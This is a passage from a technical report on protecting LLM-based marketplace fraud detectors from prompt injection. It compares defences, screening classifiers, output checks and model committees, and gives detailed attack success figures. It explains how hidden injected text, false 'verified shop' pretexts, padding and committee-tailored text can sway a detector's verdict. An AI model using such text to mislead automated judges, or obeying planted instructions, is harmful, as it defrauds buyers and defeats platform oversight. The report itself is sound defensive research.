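| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign didn't reduce either model's general usefulness, and the simpler hand-written attacks stopped working altogether.

These are large improvements, but the injected text in the tests asked for a fixed word unrelated to the task. A fraudulent seller wants the word "legitimate", which is one of the answers the operator's question allows, so a model can't recognise it as foreign to its task. A detector with only two labels may also gain less from SecAlign's extra term, because making "fraud" more likely automatically makes "legitimate" less likely. Chen and colleagues make this point about conventional classifiers.

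OpenAI's instruction hierarchy applies the same idea to more than two kinds of text. As Chen and colleagues describe it, when instructions conflict, the trained model is meant to follow the system's over the user's, and the user's over any in data, such as web search results. In a fraud detector, the operator's question would rank highest and the listing lowest. Chen and colleagues tried one simple attack on GPT-4o mini, which reportedly had this training, and it succeeded 1% of the time. They couldn't run their automated attacks because OpenAI doesn't release the model itself.

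The hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, so it does nothing about a false pretext that gives none.

A fraud detector, unlike a general assistant, can also use a model trained for a single task. According to *StruQ*, an earlier system of this kind, called Jatmo, keeps attack success below 1%. Every task needs its own model, but that matters little to a platform that asks the same question about millions of listings. The platform would still have to test the model against false claims, which can mislead even a model that has never learned to follow instructions.

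### How newer models have done

Google used similar training on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues collected conversations in which an injected instruction had worked on the model, replaced each bad response with a safe one, and trained the model on the corrected conversations. The model's ranking on a public leaderboard didn't drop. On 1,799 prompts with attacks prepared for the older Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

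The team then attacked Gemini 2.5 directly. Success rates were on average about 47 percentage points lower than in the same tests on Gemini 2.0. The most effective attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% when the injected text was in an email, but only from 100% to 94.6% when it was in a calendar entry. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often done worse against attackers who adapt, as Shi and colleagues found with several of the methods they tried.

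*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on 13 sets of tasks, including answering questions, summarising and completing code. One of the defences was SecAlign++, a successor to SecAlign. With no defence, plain injected instructions succeeded 56% of the time and the strongest attack in the study 99%. SecAlign++ cut these rates to 4% and 21%. But it also lowered the average task score when there was no attack, from 74% to 58%. A platform that lost that much accuracy on honest listings might decide that the protection wasn't worth it.

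The team also tested commercial models on one set of questions. Plain injected instructions succeeded 31% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% against GPT-5, 76% against GPT-4o mini and 83% against Gemini 3 Pro. All four models now have successors.

GPT-4o mini's 76% is very different from the 1% in Chen and colleagues' test, but the attacks were different too. Geng and colleagues used instructions that fitted the surrounding text, such as a request to include an advertisement or a false error notice. How each team supplied the text may also matter. Chen and colleagues gave the model the untrusted text as the output of a tool, which has the lowest rank in the hierarchy. Geng and colleagues describe joining the instruction and the text into one string. If the model received that string as a single message, it had no ranks to compare. An operator who pastes a listing into the same message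 as the question may lose much of the protection the provider trained into the model.

### One model reads, another part decides

Split designs limit what the model reading the listing can pass on, because that model may follow instructions from the seller. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes a version in which a "quarantined" model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a "privileged" model has the tools but never sees that text. The quarantined model's result goes into a labelled container, which the privileged model can pass along without reading the contents. This works for an assistant that forwards a summary to its user, but fails when the privileged model has to decide something based on the text.

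In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model return a whole number, a decimal number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list the designer wrote in advance. None of these can hold a sentence, so none can carry an instruction. The designer can combine several of them but must keep any series of values short, because a long enough series could encode a message.

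The team built three assistants, each with and without the split.

| Task | Tasks completed, no split | Tasks completed, with split | Attack success, no split | Attack success, with split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

In runs without an attack, the split didn't lower completion rates in shopping and scheduling, but the bug-fixing assistant solved about a third fewer problems. Jacob and colleagues think this is because bug reports often explain what is wrong in ordinary language, and much of that explanation doesn't fit into numbers and fixed categories. Fraud detection may have the same problem, since a listing's exact wording can make it suspicious.

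The shopping assistant is the closest example to a marketplace. It had to buy a suitable product from a simulated shop, and the attacker tried to stop the purchase by adding an instruction to one of the product's reviews. In the split version, the quarantined model gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The deciding model saw only the median of each score and the number of reviews.

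Taking the median of the review scores also limits the effect of a fake review. Suppose four honest reviews score a product 2, 3, 3 and 4 for support, and the seller adds a fake one that scores it 10. The average rises from 3 to 4.4, but the median is still 3. The median doesn't protect against a false listing in this way, because a listing has a single author and there are no honest scores to outweigh a false one.

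#### Protecting other listings

The true-or-false label and the confidence score in the seller-vetting prompt already fit Jacob and colleagues' restrictions, but the written summary doesn't. In Yang and colleagues' main method, the Reflector compares the answers for several sellers, so text that one seller gets into a summary could influence the verdicts on the others. The operator can prevent this by giving the Reflector only the labels and scores. The software could still save the summary for human reviewers, although a slanted summary might mislead them too.

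*Design Patterns* recommends this kind of isolation for résumés. A separate model reads each résumé and returns scores or fixed fields, and another part of the system ranks the applicants. Dishonest applicants can still raise their own scores but can't lower a rival's. On a marketplace, the same design would stop a seller from getting a competitor's listing flagged or an accomplice's approved.

### A yes-or-no answer can still be wrong

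Suppose a platform builds the strictest possible version of this design. A quarantined model reads the drill listing and decides whether it is fraudulent. The model can return only "yes" or "no", and ordinary software blocks or publishes the listing accordingly.

| What the seller wants | What the software receives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of an accomplice's listing | A yes or no about the drill | The attack fails |
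| A copy of customer records | A yes or no about the drill | The attack fails |
| Approval of the drill listing | "No" | The attack succeeds if the model gives this answer |

As its designers promise, the restriction stops the seller's instructions from reaching the software and prevents damage from spreading to other listings or tools. But the drill seller wants to change the one answer the model can still return. When Koide and colleagues tested the yes-or-no login question, injected text spoiled up to a quarter of the answers.

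*Design Patterns* discusses a similar limit in a system that looks for invoices. A model reads each file and answers whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can trick the model into answering "yes", but the attacker could have achieved the same thing by supplying a real invoice. This argument is weaker for fraud detection. A dishonest seller can sometimes write a listing that looks entirely honest, but may need to keep a suspicious detail, such as the very low price that attracts buyers, and injected text can help the listing pass despite it.

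Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from the attacks their design is meant to stop, and list deception among its limitations. The 0% in their results therefore shows that injected instructions failed, but not that the quarantined model's numbers and answers were right.

A platform could have the quarantined model extract narrower facts instead of giving a verdict. The model might choose the product's category from one list and its brand from another, and record whether the seller claims to be an authorised dealer. Software that never reads the listing could then combine these answers with the price and the account's history. A seller would have to falsify several answers, some of which would be easy to check. However, none of the three test cases involved fraud, and Jacob and colleagues found that choosing the right fields can take considerable work. A fraud that depends on something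 outside those fields would go unnoticed.

### What perfect separation would leave

False pretexts and benign padding would survive perfect separation, because they work as evidence. The standard rule for updating odds shows how a false claim can change a verdict:

odds of fraud after a claim = odds before × P(claim | fraud) / P(claim | honest)

Suppose the drill listing looks 80% likely to be fraudulent (odds of 4 to 1), and the platform blocks anything above 70%. The seller then adds a false claim that the shop has passed a check. If the model assumes that honest sellers make this claim twice as often as dishonest ones, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of fraud. The platform then publishes the listing, even though the model has followed the operator's instruction throughout.

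Padding a listing with harmless sentences can work through many small changes. Suppose a model treats each such sentence as slightly more typical of honest sellers and multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.9. Ten sentences would then lower an 80% probability of fraud to 58%. Real language models don't apply this rule explicitly, and nobody knows what weights they give to such sentences. The example only shows how a detector can go wrong without confusing data with instructions.

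Geng and colleagues tested SecAlign++ on questions that a model had to answer from retrieved passages. It cut the success rate of plain injected instructions from 49% to 5%, but when the attacker instead put false facts in the passages, the rate fell only from 81% to 58%. The model had no way to check the passages. A fraud detector may have other evidence, such as the price, so the 58% doesn't carry over directly. Geng and colleagues also cite OpenAI's observation that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. If so, training that targets instructions will address a shrinking share of the problem.

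#### Telling the model to discount what it can't check

A good reply to this argument is that a dishonest seller can type "verified shop" as easily as an honest one, so a careful judge would give the claim almost no weight. The two probabilities in the formula would be nearly equal, so the odds would barely change. An operator can tell the model to reason this way.

In their combined defence, Koide and colleagues similarly instruct the model to ignore excuses such as "demo" or "research" and to treat such text only as evidence about the page. The wording needs care, because a false pretext already works by being taken as evidence. The prompt also has to specify that this evidence is weak.

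The instruction should work best for claims about the platform itself. The platform never records the results of its checks in a seller's description, so it can tell the model that any such results there are false, and perhaps a reason for suspicion. Detectors can resist a familiar pretext. The judging system Jev did so in the late-2026 phishing tests, but forged results of earlier checks still got some emails past it.

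Other claims are harder to dismiss because honest sellers make them too, usually without proof. If a model using the seller-vetting prompt ignored everything it couldn't verify, it would have little left to judge. If it treated unverified claims as suspicious, it would flag many honest shops. The model also may not apply the rule consistently, since an instruction added to the prompt has the same weaknesses as any other warning.

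Padding makes no claims, so a rule about claims does nothing against it. The operator could tell the model to judge the most suspicious passage by itself, but the model would first have to find that passage. A marketplace, unlike most email providers, has the simpler option of limiting the length of the description. This leaves less room for padding whatever the model does.

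## Can injected text be caught before the verdict?

A platform can screen a listing for injected text before the fraud detector judges it, or at least before the platform acts on the verdict. The best screens catch most explicit instructions and rarely flag ordinary text. But injected text is probably so rare that most alarms would still be false. A screen that looks for instructions will also usually miss false pretexts and benign padding.

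### Known phrases

The screen that takes the least computing power searches the text for phrases typical of prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues used this method in their survey of the web because running a trained model on that many pages would have taken too much computation. Software can look for thousands of phrases in a single pass through a page.

The phrase search flagged 20,350 pages, and the team confirmed injected text on fewer than half of them. The rest were false positives, which made up only about nine in every million pages searched. They still outnumbered the real cases because injected text was just as rare. The survey can't show how much injected text the search missed.

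In Google's survey, too, most of the first matches were harmless. A list of phrases can't determine whether suspicious text looks out of place on a page, so the team had Gemini check for that.

### Small trained classifiers

A small classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score, and the operator chooses the score above which a text counts as suspicious. Such classifiers cost much less to run than a large language model and can recognise attacks whose wording isn't on any list. An early study, *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024), used 467,057 prompts, of which 23.5% were malicious. Its best classifier had precision and recall of about 87%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless prompts.

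In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 classifiers and two language models on text that AI agents read while they work. One set of records, from a simulated shop and airline, is fairly close to marketplace data. Liu added published attack instructions to the product names, which sellers write on a marketplace, producing 584 records with injected text to compare with 1,533 harmless ones. A second set contains office, travel and banking records, and a third, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code.

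The table shows six of the classifiers and one of the language models. The second column gives the false positive rate at the default setting. For the last three columns, Liu adjusted each screen to flag 1% of the harmless texts in the same set, then measured the share of attacks it caught.

| Screen | Harmless shop and airline records flagged | Attacks caught in product names | Attacks caught in office, travel and banking records | Attacks caught in BIPIA |
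|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |
| Sheltron | 4.4% | 95.2% | 20.1% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.0% | 90.8% | 73.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 46.2% | 15.2% | 72.2% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (language model) | 5.4% | 78.3% | 55.3% | 8.3% |

A detector's good result on one test set is a poor guide to how it will do on another. PIGuard did best on BIPIA, but its training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA. The training data also included most of the product-name instructions, as short separate prompts, yet PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks with those instructions and 56% of those with new ones. Detection seems to depend more on the format around the instruction than on the instruction itself.

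Format affects false alarms too. ProtectAI v2, an older classifier, flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 67% of the harmless shop and airline records. PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence. A platform would therefore have to test a screen on its own listings, in the exact format the screen receives.

Horizon-Labs's 100% comes from a fairly easy test. An instruction probably stands out more in a product name than in a long description, and the 62 instructions told agents to take actions, not to approve a listing.

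Detectors make more mistakes on harmless text that resembles an attack. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts they took from public collections. None of their own three classifiers, at any threshold, reached an F1 of 0.95 while flagging 10% or fewer of these prompts. They chose the prompts to provoke errors, so the rates on ordinary listings should be much lower. But listings also contain instructions, such as how to wash a jumper or charge a drill. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a combined defence flagged 5.7% of harmless texts, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation.

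### A second language model

An operator can instead ask a second language model whether a listing contains injected instructions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WAInjectBench*, using GPT-4o on 991 attack texts and 2,707 harmless ones from comments, emails, image captions and web pages. GPT-4o caught 28% of the attacks and flagged 0.1% of the harmless texts. Flagging a text whenever GPT-4o or any of four other screens raised an alarm increased these rates to 31% and 1.7%.

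*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the second model less to read and clearer criteria. It first finds the short passages that most influenced the main model's answer. The second model then compares these passages with written rules about what counts as prompt injection, gives a brief reason, and copies out any instruction it finds. Because the method needs the main model's answer, a fraud detector could run it only after the verdict, but still before the platform published anything.

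On a sample of 200 agent tasks, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. Wang and colleagues use this drop to measure the effect on harmless input and don't report a false positive rate. In the one false alarm they describe, an assistant that was supposed to buy pencils came across a genuine email asking for a light bulb, and the second model classified the request as an attack.

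Each check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre processor, so a million listings would need about 2,300 hours of processor time. Wang and colleagues recommend running the check only on risky actions.

The question put to the second model also affects what it catches. Liu asked two language models whether a text tried to make an assistant do something its user hadn't requested, and one of them caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that change how a model answers its original question. An injected request for a favourable verdict is an attack of that kind, so a platform would need to ask specifically about attempts to influence the verdict. The screening model can itself be misled by the text it reads.

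### Comparing what the buyer sees with what the detector reads

Injected text is often invisible to people. About 87% of the injected texts that Khodayari and colleagues found were hidden from visitors, and Koide and colleagues built their phishing attacks around the same difference between what people see and what the model reads. A screening step can check for that difference without knowing how the attacker hid the text.

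*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that looks for hidden prompt injections in web pages and PDF files. It extracts the text and looks for passages similar in meaning to ten suspicious phrases. For each match, it makes an image of that part of the page as a reader would see it and reads the image with character recognition. If the suspicious words are in the extracted text but not in the image, the tool reports them as hidden. It therefore does not flag a security article that openly discusses prompt injection.

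Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference and got three alarms, all false (0.092%). Murray also tested it on 119 real documents, more than half of them CVs, that contained text addressed to language models. The tool flagged all 113 documents in which the text was hidden and none of the six in which it was visible. The perfect detection rate for hidden text is less impressive than it looks, because Murray found most of these documents by searching for phrases much like the ones the tool looks for.

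The false alarms came from character recognition errors, two of them on non-English letters, so a marketplace with listings in many languages might have more false alarms. The tool also took 44 to 68 seconds per document on a laptop.

A comparison needs both the embedded text and the rendered page. According to *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a screen that checks only the text can miss words inside an image, while one that checks only the rendered page can miss hidden text. A marketplace has an easier job than a general document checker because it controls how listings appear, so it could give the detector only what a buyer would see. Advertisements are harder because they lead to pages that the advertiser controls.

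### One million listings

Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000,000 listings, of which 1,000 contain injected text. A screen catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With injected text | 950 | 50 |
| Without injected text | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. If the platform automatically rejected every flagged listing, it would block more than ten listings without injected text for every one that contained it. Most of the sellers behind those ten would be honest and would not know why their listings had been rejected.

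Human review is more reasonable. Checking all the alarms at one minute per listing would take about 180 hours, which a large platform could staff. But reviewers who dismiss ten out of eleven alarms may become careless with the eleventh, which Murray calls alert fatigue.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching the last 50 attacks. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, there would be 999 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be correct. The platform could also screen every listing with a fast detector and use a slower one only on the listings flagged by the first. At AgentWatcher's speed, checking the 10,940 flagged listings would take about 25 hours, compared with 2,300 hours for all of them.

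Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when successful attacks are rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant. Fewer than 1% of the attempts fully succeeded, so a classifier that labelled every attempt a failure would be more than 99% accurate without detecting any of the successful attacks.

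False alarms also add up when a platform screens each part of a listing separately. In the *WAInjectBench* tests, the combined screen flagged 2.5% of harmless comments. Assuming the errors are independent, Liu and colleagues estimate that it would flag 15.5% of harmless pages with an average of nearly seven comments.

The share of listings with injected text is unknown. If it were as low as the eight pages per million in the Common Crawl survey, the screen in the example would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

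The programmer Simon Willison argues that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks is nearly worthless for security, because attackers look for the remaining 1% and a single success can expose private data. This is less of a problem for a fraud detector without tools, since each success lets through only one listing. Stopping 950 out of 1,000 malicious listings would be very useful, unless sellers could keep resubmitting until one got through.

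### Is injected text a sign of fraud?

An honest seller has little reason to include text telling an automated reviewer what to decide. A platform could therefore count such text against the seller, as Sublime's system did with hidden text in a phishing email, even if the text had no effect on the model.

Confirmed injected text could be strong evidence of fraud. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 1,000 fraudulent listings contains it and only one in 100,000 honest ones does. By the rule for updating odds, finding it would multiply the odds of fraud by 100. The drill listing's chance of being fraudulent would rise from 80% to more than 99%. A listing with a 1% chance would rise to about 50%, which justifies a review but not a ban. An unconfirmed alarm from the screen in the previous example would be much weaker evidence.

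The text's purpose and who put it there also affect how much it counts against a seller. Someone selling a book about AI security may quote an attack in the description. A shop may have an honest reason to hide a notice on its own website telling AI crawlers not to copy its photographs, and a detector that checks the site will read it. Murray found a research paper with hidden instructions meant to expose reviewers who used AI. A request to approve the listing is much harder to explain innocently.

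Some sellers may not know their pages contain injected text. In the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injected texts, and one template appeared on 1,018 hosts. Google found promotional instructions that seemed to come from automated marketing software. A seller who copies a page design or buys such software could publish injected text without reading it.

If a platform banned every seller whose page contained injected text, a competitor could try to get a seller banned by posting some in a review. Khodayari and colleagues found 220 injected texts in comments and similar contributions from visitors, although none of their categories covers attempts to get a competitor banned. The platform can largely prevent such bans by checking its records of who submitted each piece of text and holding sellers responsible only for their own. It should also let sellers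 explain or remove the text before banning them, since their accounts may have been hacked.

### Lies and filler contain no instructions

A false claim that a shop has passed the platform's checks contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions won't flag it. Widening the filter to cover every unproven claim would also flag many honest sellers.

The *WAInjectBench* tests give some idea of how large this gap is. They included 390 attack texts that try to steer a model without an explicit instruction. The five screens together caught 8% of those in image captions and none of those in web pages. The texts weren't false claims about a seller, so the results are only a rough guide to fraud. In another test, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 70% to 36% when the researchers rewrote attacks to remove the explicit instructions but keep the purpose.

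A screen with written rules, like AgentWatcher's, could still catch some false pretexts by flagging any listing that reports the results of the platform's own checks.

These screens can miss padded attacks even when they include an instruction. The five screens together caught only 1% of one group of 216 *WAInjectBench* attacks in which other text surrounded the instruction. When padding is the whole attack, there is no instruction to find. A separate check for off-topic text could spot a romance novel in a drill listing, but several paragraphs about drills would look like an ordinary long description.

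## What do output checks and outside evidence add?

Screening a listing for injected text misses most false claims and padding, so a platform also needs to catch bad verdicts after the model gives them. Format checks stop malformed verdicts from reaching the software that publishes listings, but they don't stop wrong ones. Facts that the seller didn't write can expose a wrong verdict, but a platform has few such facts about new sellers, whom it most needs to check.

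### Checking the form of an answer

In output validation, ordinary software checks the model's answer against fixed rules before acting on it. Koide and colleagues' defence for phishing detectors checks that the answer is valid JSON with every required field and no others, and that each value has the right data type and is within the permitted range.

The table applies these checks to two invented answers about the drill shop.

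| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud label | "probably fine" | false |
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Summary | The price is far too low for a new shop, which suggests fraud. | The shop has passed a platform check, and a sale explains the price. |
| Correct JSON? | Yes | Yes |
| All required fields and no others? | Yes | Yes |
| Correct types? | No, the label must be true or false | Yes |
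| Permitted values? | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Result | Held for review | Shop approved |

The output check rejects answer A, whose summary is right, and accepts answer B, which is wrong. Koide and colleagues give real GPT-5 examples of both, including one with a nonsense word in the true-or-false field.

Software can safely correct minor errors in a model's output, such as quotation marks around the word "true", because the intended answer is clear. Koide and colleagues' defence corrects minor errors automatically and treats serious ones, such as a missing field, as possible signs of injection.

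Software that repairs a malformed reply should never guess the verdict. *Scam Shield* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector in which four conventional classifiers judge each message and a language model decides when they disagree. The model is supposed to answer only "yes" or "no", and the software uses the last "yes" or "no" in the reply. If the model wrote "There is no doubt that this is a scam", the software would pick out the "no" in "no doubt" and record the message as harmless.

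If the reply contains neither word, the software takes a majority vote of the four classifiers and breaks ties by following the classifier that performed best in tests. Every message gets a verdict, but text that keeps both words out of the model's reply sends the decision back to classifiers that have already disagreed. A platform that fails closed would instead hold the message for a person to review, perhaps after querying the model once more.

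### Evidence the suspect did not write

The platform's own records would have exposed the error in answer B. Other evidence from outside the listing can test other claims.

| Evidence | Who produces it | When it is missing or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Known brand domains | Brands, through a list that the platform keeps | The brand isn't on the list, has a new domain, or the shop doesn't imitate a brand |
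| Account history | The platform | The account is new, hacked or bought |
| Payment patterns | Buyers, sellers and banks | The shop has few sales, or ordinary people make payments for the fraudster |
| Complaints and reviews | Buyers | Nobody has complained yet, or the reviews are fake or unfair |

Outside evidence helped a great deal in one test on scam websites. *ScamFerret* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) let a language model look up domain registrations, security certificates, search results and social media posts before it judged a site. On four types of English-language scam, GPT-4's detection rate was 79.0% when it saw only the web address and front page, and 96.4% with the full system. Its false positive rate fell from 12.5% to 2.0%. The full system could also read the site's other pages, so outside evidence doesn't account for the whole gain. The test, from April 2024, didn't include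 injected text.

Outside evidence can also mislead a detector. GPT-4 sometimes took a lack of reviews as a sign that a site was legitimate. It also raised false alarms about honest sites that had bad reviews or used privacy services to hide the domain owner's name. Of the 33 scams that GPT-4 missed, 14 were on subdomains of a single domain whose registration was about to be deleted, and this changing status led to inconsistent answers.

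Numerical records leave no room for written instructions. *PromoGuardian* (2025) reports that Meituan, a Chinese online platform, looks for suspicious purchases with models that use 239 statistics per user, including quantities and amounts over the past 7, 14 and 30 days. Fraudsters who exploit the platform's discounts get around such models by giving ordinary users cash or gifts to place orders for them, so each order comes from an account with an honest history.

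The drill shop opened last week, so most of its 30-day record would be empty, as would an honest new shop's. If the platform treats missing history as suspicious, it will reject honest newcomers, but if it ignores the gap, a fraudster can avoid the check by opening new accounts. Even basic company details may be missing, since Yang and colleagues' seller-vetting prompt includes a note that some sellers have no company name. Complaints also arrive too late to protect the first buyers.

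Outside evidence also takes time and money to collect. The scam-website system could make up to ten lookups per site. A platform's own records should be much faster and cheaper to consult, and a seller can't edit them.

### Should the model weigh this evidence?

Adding a fact to the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will use it correctly. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested language models that use reports from several analysis tools, some of them corrupted, to identify attacks in network traffic. One system also gave the models a trust score based on similarity to known cases. In all 307 cases where the models adopted the corrupted answer, the trust score favoured the right one. In 88% of them, the model's explanation cited the similarity check as support for the wrong answer.

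A fixed rule that used the same score never adopted the corrupted answer. A platform should therefore use ordinary software wherever a simple comparison is enough. Software can look up whether a web address is on a brand's list or whether a shop has passed a check, and block a listing that fails, regardless of the model's output. The model is still useful for questions that no simple rule can answer, such as whether a product description makes sense.

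### InjectDefuser

Koide and colleagues combined three defences in InjectDefuser. The first is a stronger prompt with unpredictable markers, a warning about injected text, and the web address split into its parts. The second is a brand lookup. A small language model identifies the brand from the page's title and description, and a database supplies that brand's real domains for the main model to compare with the page's address. The third is output validation.

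The table shows how many of the 2,000 altered login pages from the main phishing test still succeeded.

| Model | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 522 | 26.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 733 | 36.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,233 | 61.7% |

GPT-5 did even better than its rate suggests, because all five of its failures were malformed answers. A platform that blocked a page whenever the model's answer was malformed would have approved none of the 2,000 pages. Llama failed on most pages even with all three defences. Koide and colleagues acknowledge that InjectDefuser doesn't remove a model's weakness, so the choice of model still matters a great deal.

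On the real phishing pages, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 117 of 225 cases (52.0%) with the minimal prompt and 20 (8.9%) with InjectDefuser. The detailed prompt without InjectDefuser reduced successful attacks to 47. Much of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions for recognising phishing, which are easy to add.

#### Which part does the work?

Koide and colleagues tested the three defences only together, so the paper doesn't show how much output checks and outside evidence add. To measure each defence's effect, they would have had to remove one at a time.

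Output validation probably contributed little to the measured improvement. This test counts malformed answers as successful attacks, so validation can lower the attack success rate only by repairing an answer, not by holding it for review. Most of the gain probably came from the prompt, the brand lookup or both. Validation is still useful in practice because it lets a platform fail closed.

The test also favoured the brand lookup, because the team filled its database with the brands that the test pages imitated. Koide and colleagues note that missing brands and outdated entries would limit the lookup in practice. The lookup also starts from a title and description that the phisher wrote, so a phisher could try to mislead the small model that reads them. On a marketplace, the lookup would help against a seller posing as a famous toolmaker, but not against one selling unbranded drills under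 an invented shop name.

#### What it costs

InjectDefuser wrongly flagged 1.2% of 250 legitimate websites with GPT-5 but 25.2% with Gemma. Gemma's resistance may therefore have improved partly because it became more likely to call any page phishing. Koide and colleagues warn that strong instructions about injection can make a model mistake ordinary text on genuine sites for an attack. They added the brand lookup partly to prevent this, but it evidently wasn't enough with Gemma.

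Processing each site with GPT-5 took 14.65 seconds, including 3.08 seconds for InjectDefuser's own steps. Those steps would add about 860 hours of processing for a million sites, which a platform could spread over many machines. The longer prompt cost at least $0.00072 more per site, or $720 per million. The added time and expense are modest compared with the benefit for a platform using GPT-5, but for one using Gemma, false alarms would probably be a much bigger problem than the extra computation.

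### Several models voting

A platform could also judge each listing by a majority vote of several models. Maloyan tested committees of models from different families against the adaptive attack on judges.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None, most vulnerable model | 73.8% |
| Three filters combined | 42.1% |
| Committee of three models | 39.4% |
| Committee of five models | 26.8% |
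| Committee of seven models | 19.3% |

The comparison with 73.8% overstates the benefit of committees, because that was the attack's success rate against the weakest model. The same attack succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3 Opus alone. Switching to a better model would therefore have helped about as much as using a committee of three, although the larger committees did clearly better than any single model. A committee of seven needs about seven times as much computation, but Maloyan estimates that it adds only about 8% to the response time if the models run in parallel.

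The earlier paper on the same experiments, *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), gives a range of 10.2 to 26.8% for mixed committees of five to seven models.

#### Do the models make the same mistakes?

Voting works best when each model is usually right and the models err independently. Suppose an attack fools each of three models 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, it fools at least two of them 21.6% of the time. If the same texts fool all three, the rate stays at 30%, and the extra models add only cost. If the attack fools each model 70% of the time and the errors are independent, voting raises the rate to 78.4%.

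The three open models in Maloyan's tests were wrong more than half the time under attack, so this standard argument for voting can't explain the committees' success. Maloyan suggests that text tailored to one model often fails on models with different designs. This protection is partial, since 50.5 to 62.6% of the attacks that worked on one open model also worked on another. The protection may also be weaker against a seller who keeps revising a listing, because that seller can adapt the text to the whole committee.

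Models also share many ordinary errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was really worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 votes, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

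The nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the models had made independent errors, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven. The test involved neither fraud nor deliberate attacks, so we can't use it to predict how often injected text would fool several models at once. But it shows that we can't assume models from different companies make independent errors.

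A platform could hold any listing that even one model flags, instead of following the majority. Injected text would then have to fool every model. But a false alarm from any one model would also put a legitimate listing on hold. If the platform ran InjectDefuser with both GPT-5 and Gemma, it would hold at least 25.2% of legitimate sites, because Gemma alone flags that many.

Different kinds of detectors are more likely to make different errors. A conventional text classifier can't follow an injected instruction, although padding may still fool it, and a model given only payment records doesn't receive the injected text. In Chang and colleagues' tests on reworded scam messages, adding the four conventional classifiers raised accuracy from 87% to 90%. It also cut the average time per message from 1.91 to 0.83 seconds, because the language model handled only the cases on which the classifiers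 disagreed. The team didn't test injected instructions, but in this design injected text can affect the language model's verdict only if the classifiers disagree.

### Can a human reviewer catch the error?

A platform can't have people check every listing, but it can have them check the ones that could cause the largest losses. A reviewer who sees only what a buyer would see won't see hidden instructions, and can check the seller's claims against the platform's records. Fraudsters could keep each listing below the value that triggers a review, so the platform would have to add up the value across related listings and accounts.

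The reviewer judges less independently when starting from the model's summary. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked five groups of 25 people to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers, and half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw | Answers they accepted | Judgements that were correct |
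|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 57.3% | 53.8% |
| An explanation of why the answer was right | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 57.3% | 60.4% |

These results imply that people accepted roughly 53% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% when they saw a supporting explanation, and 47% when they saw arguments on both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Fraud reviewers are better placed than the participants to spot wrong answers because they have experience and can check records. But a fraudster may have influenced the explanation a reviewer reads, which increases the risk.

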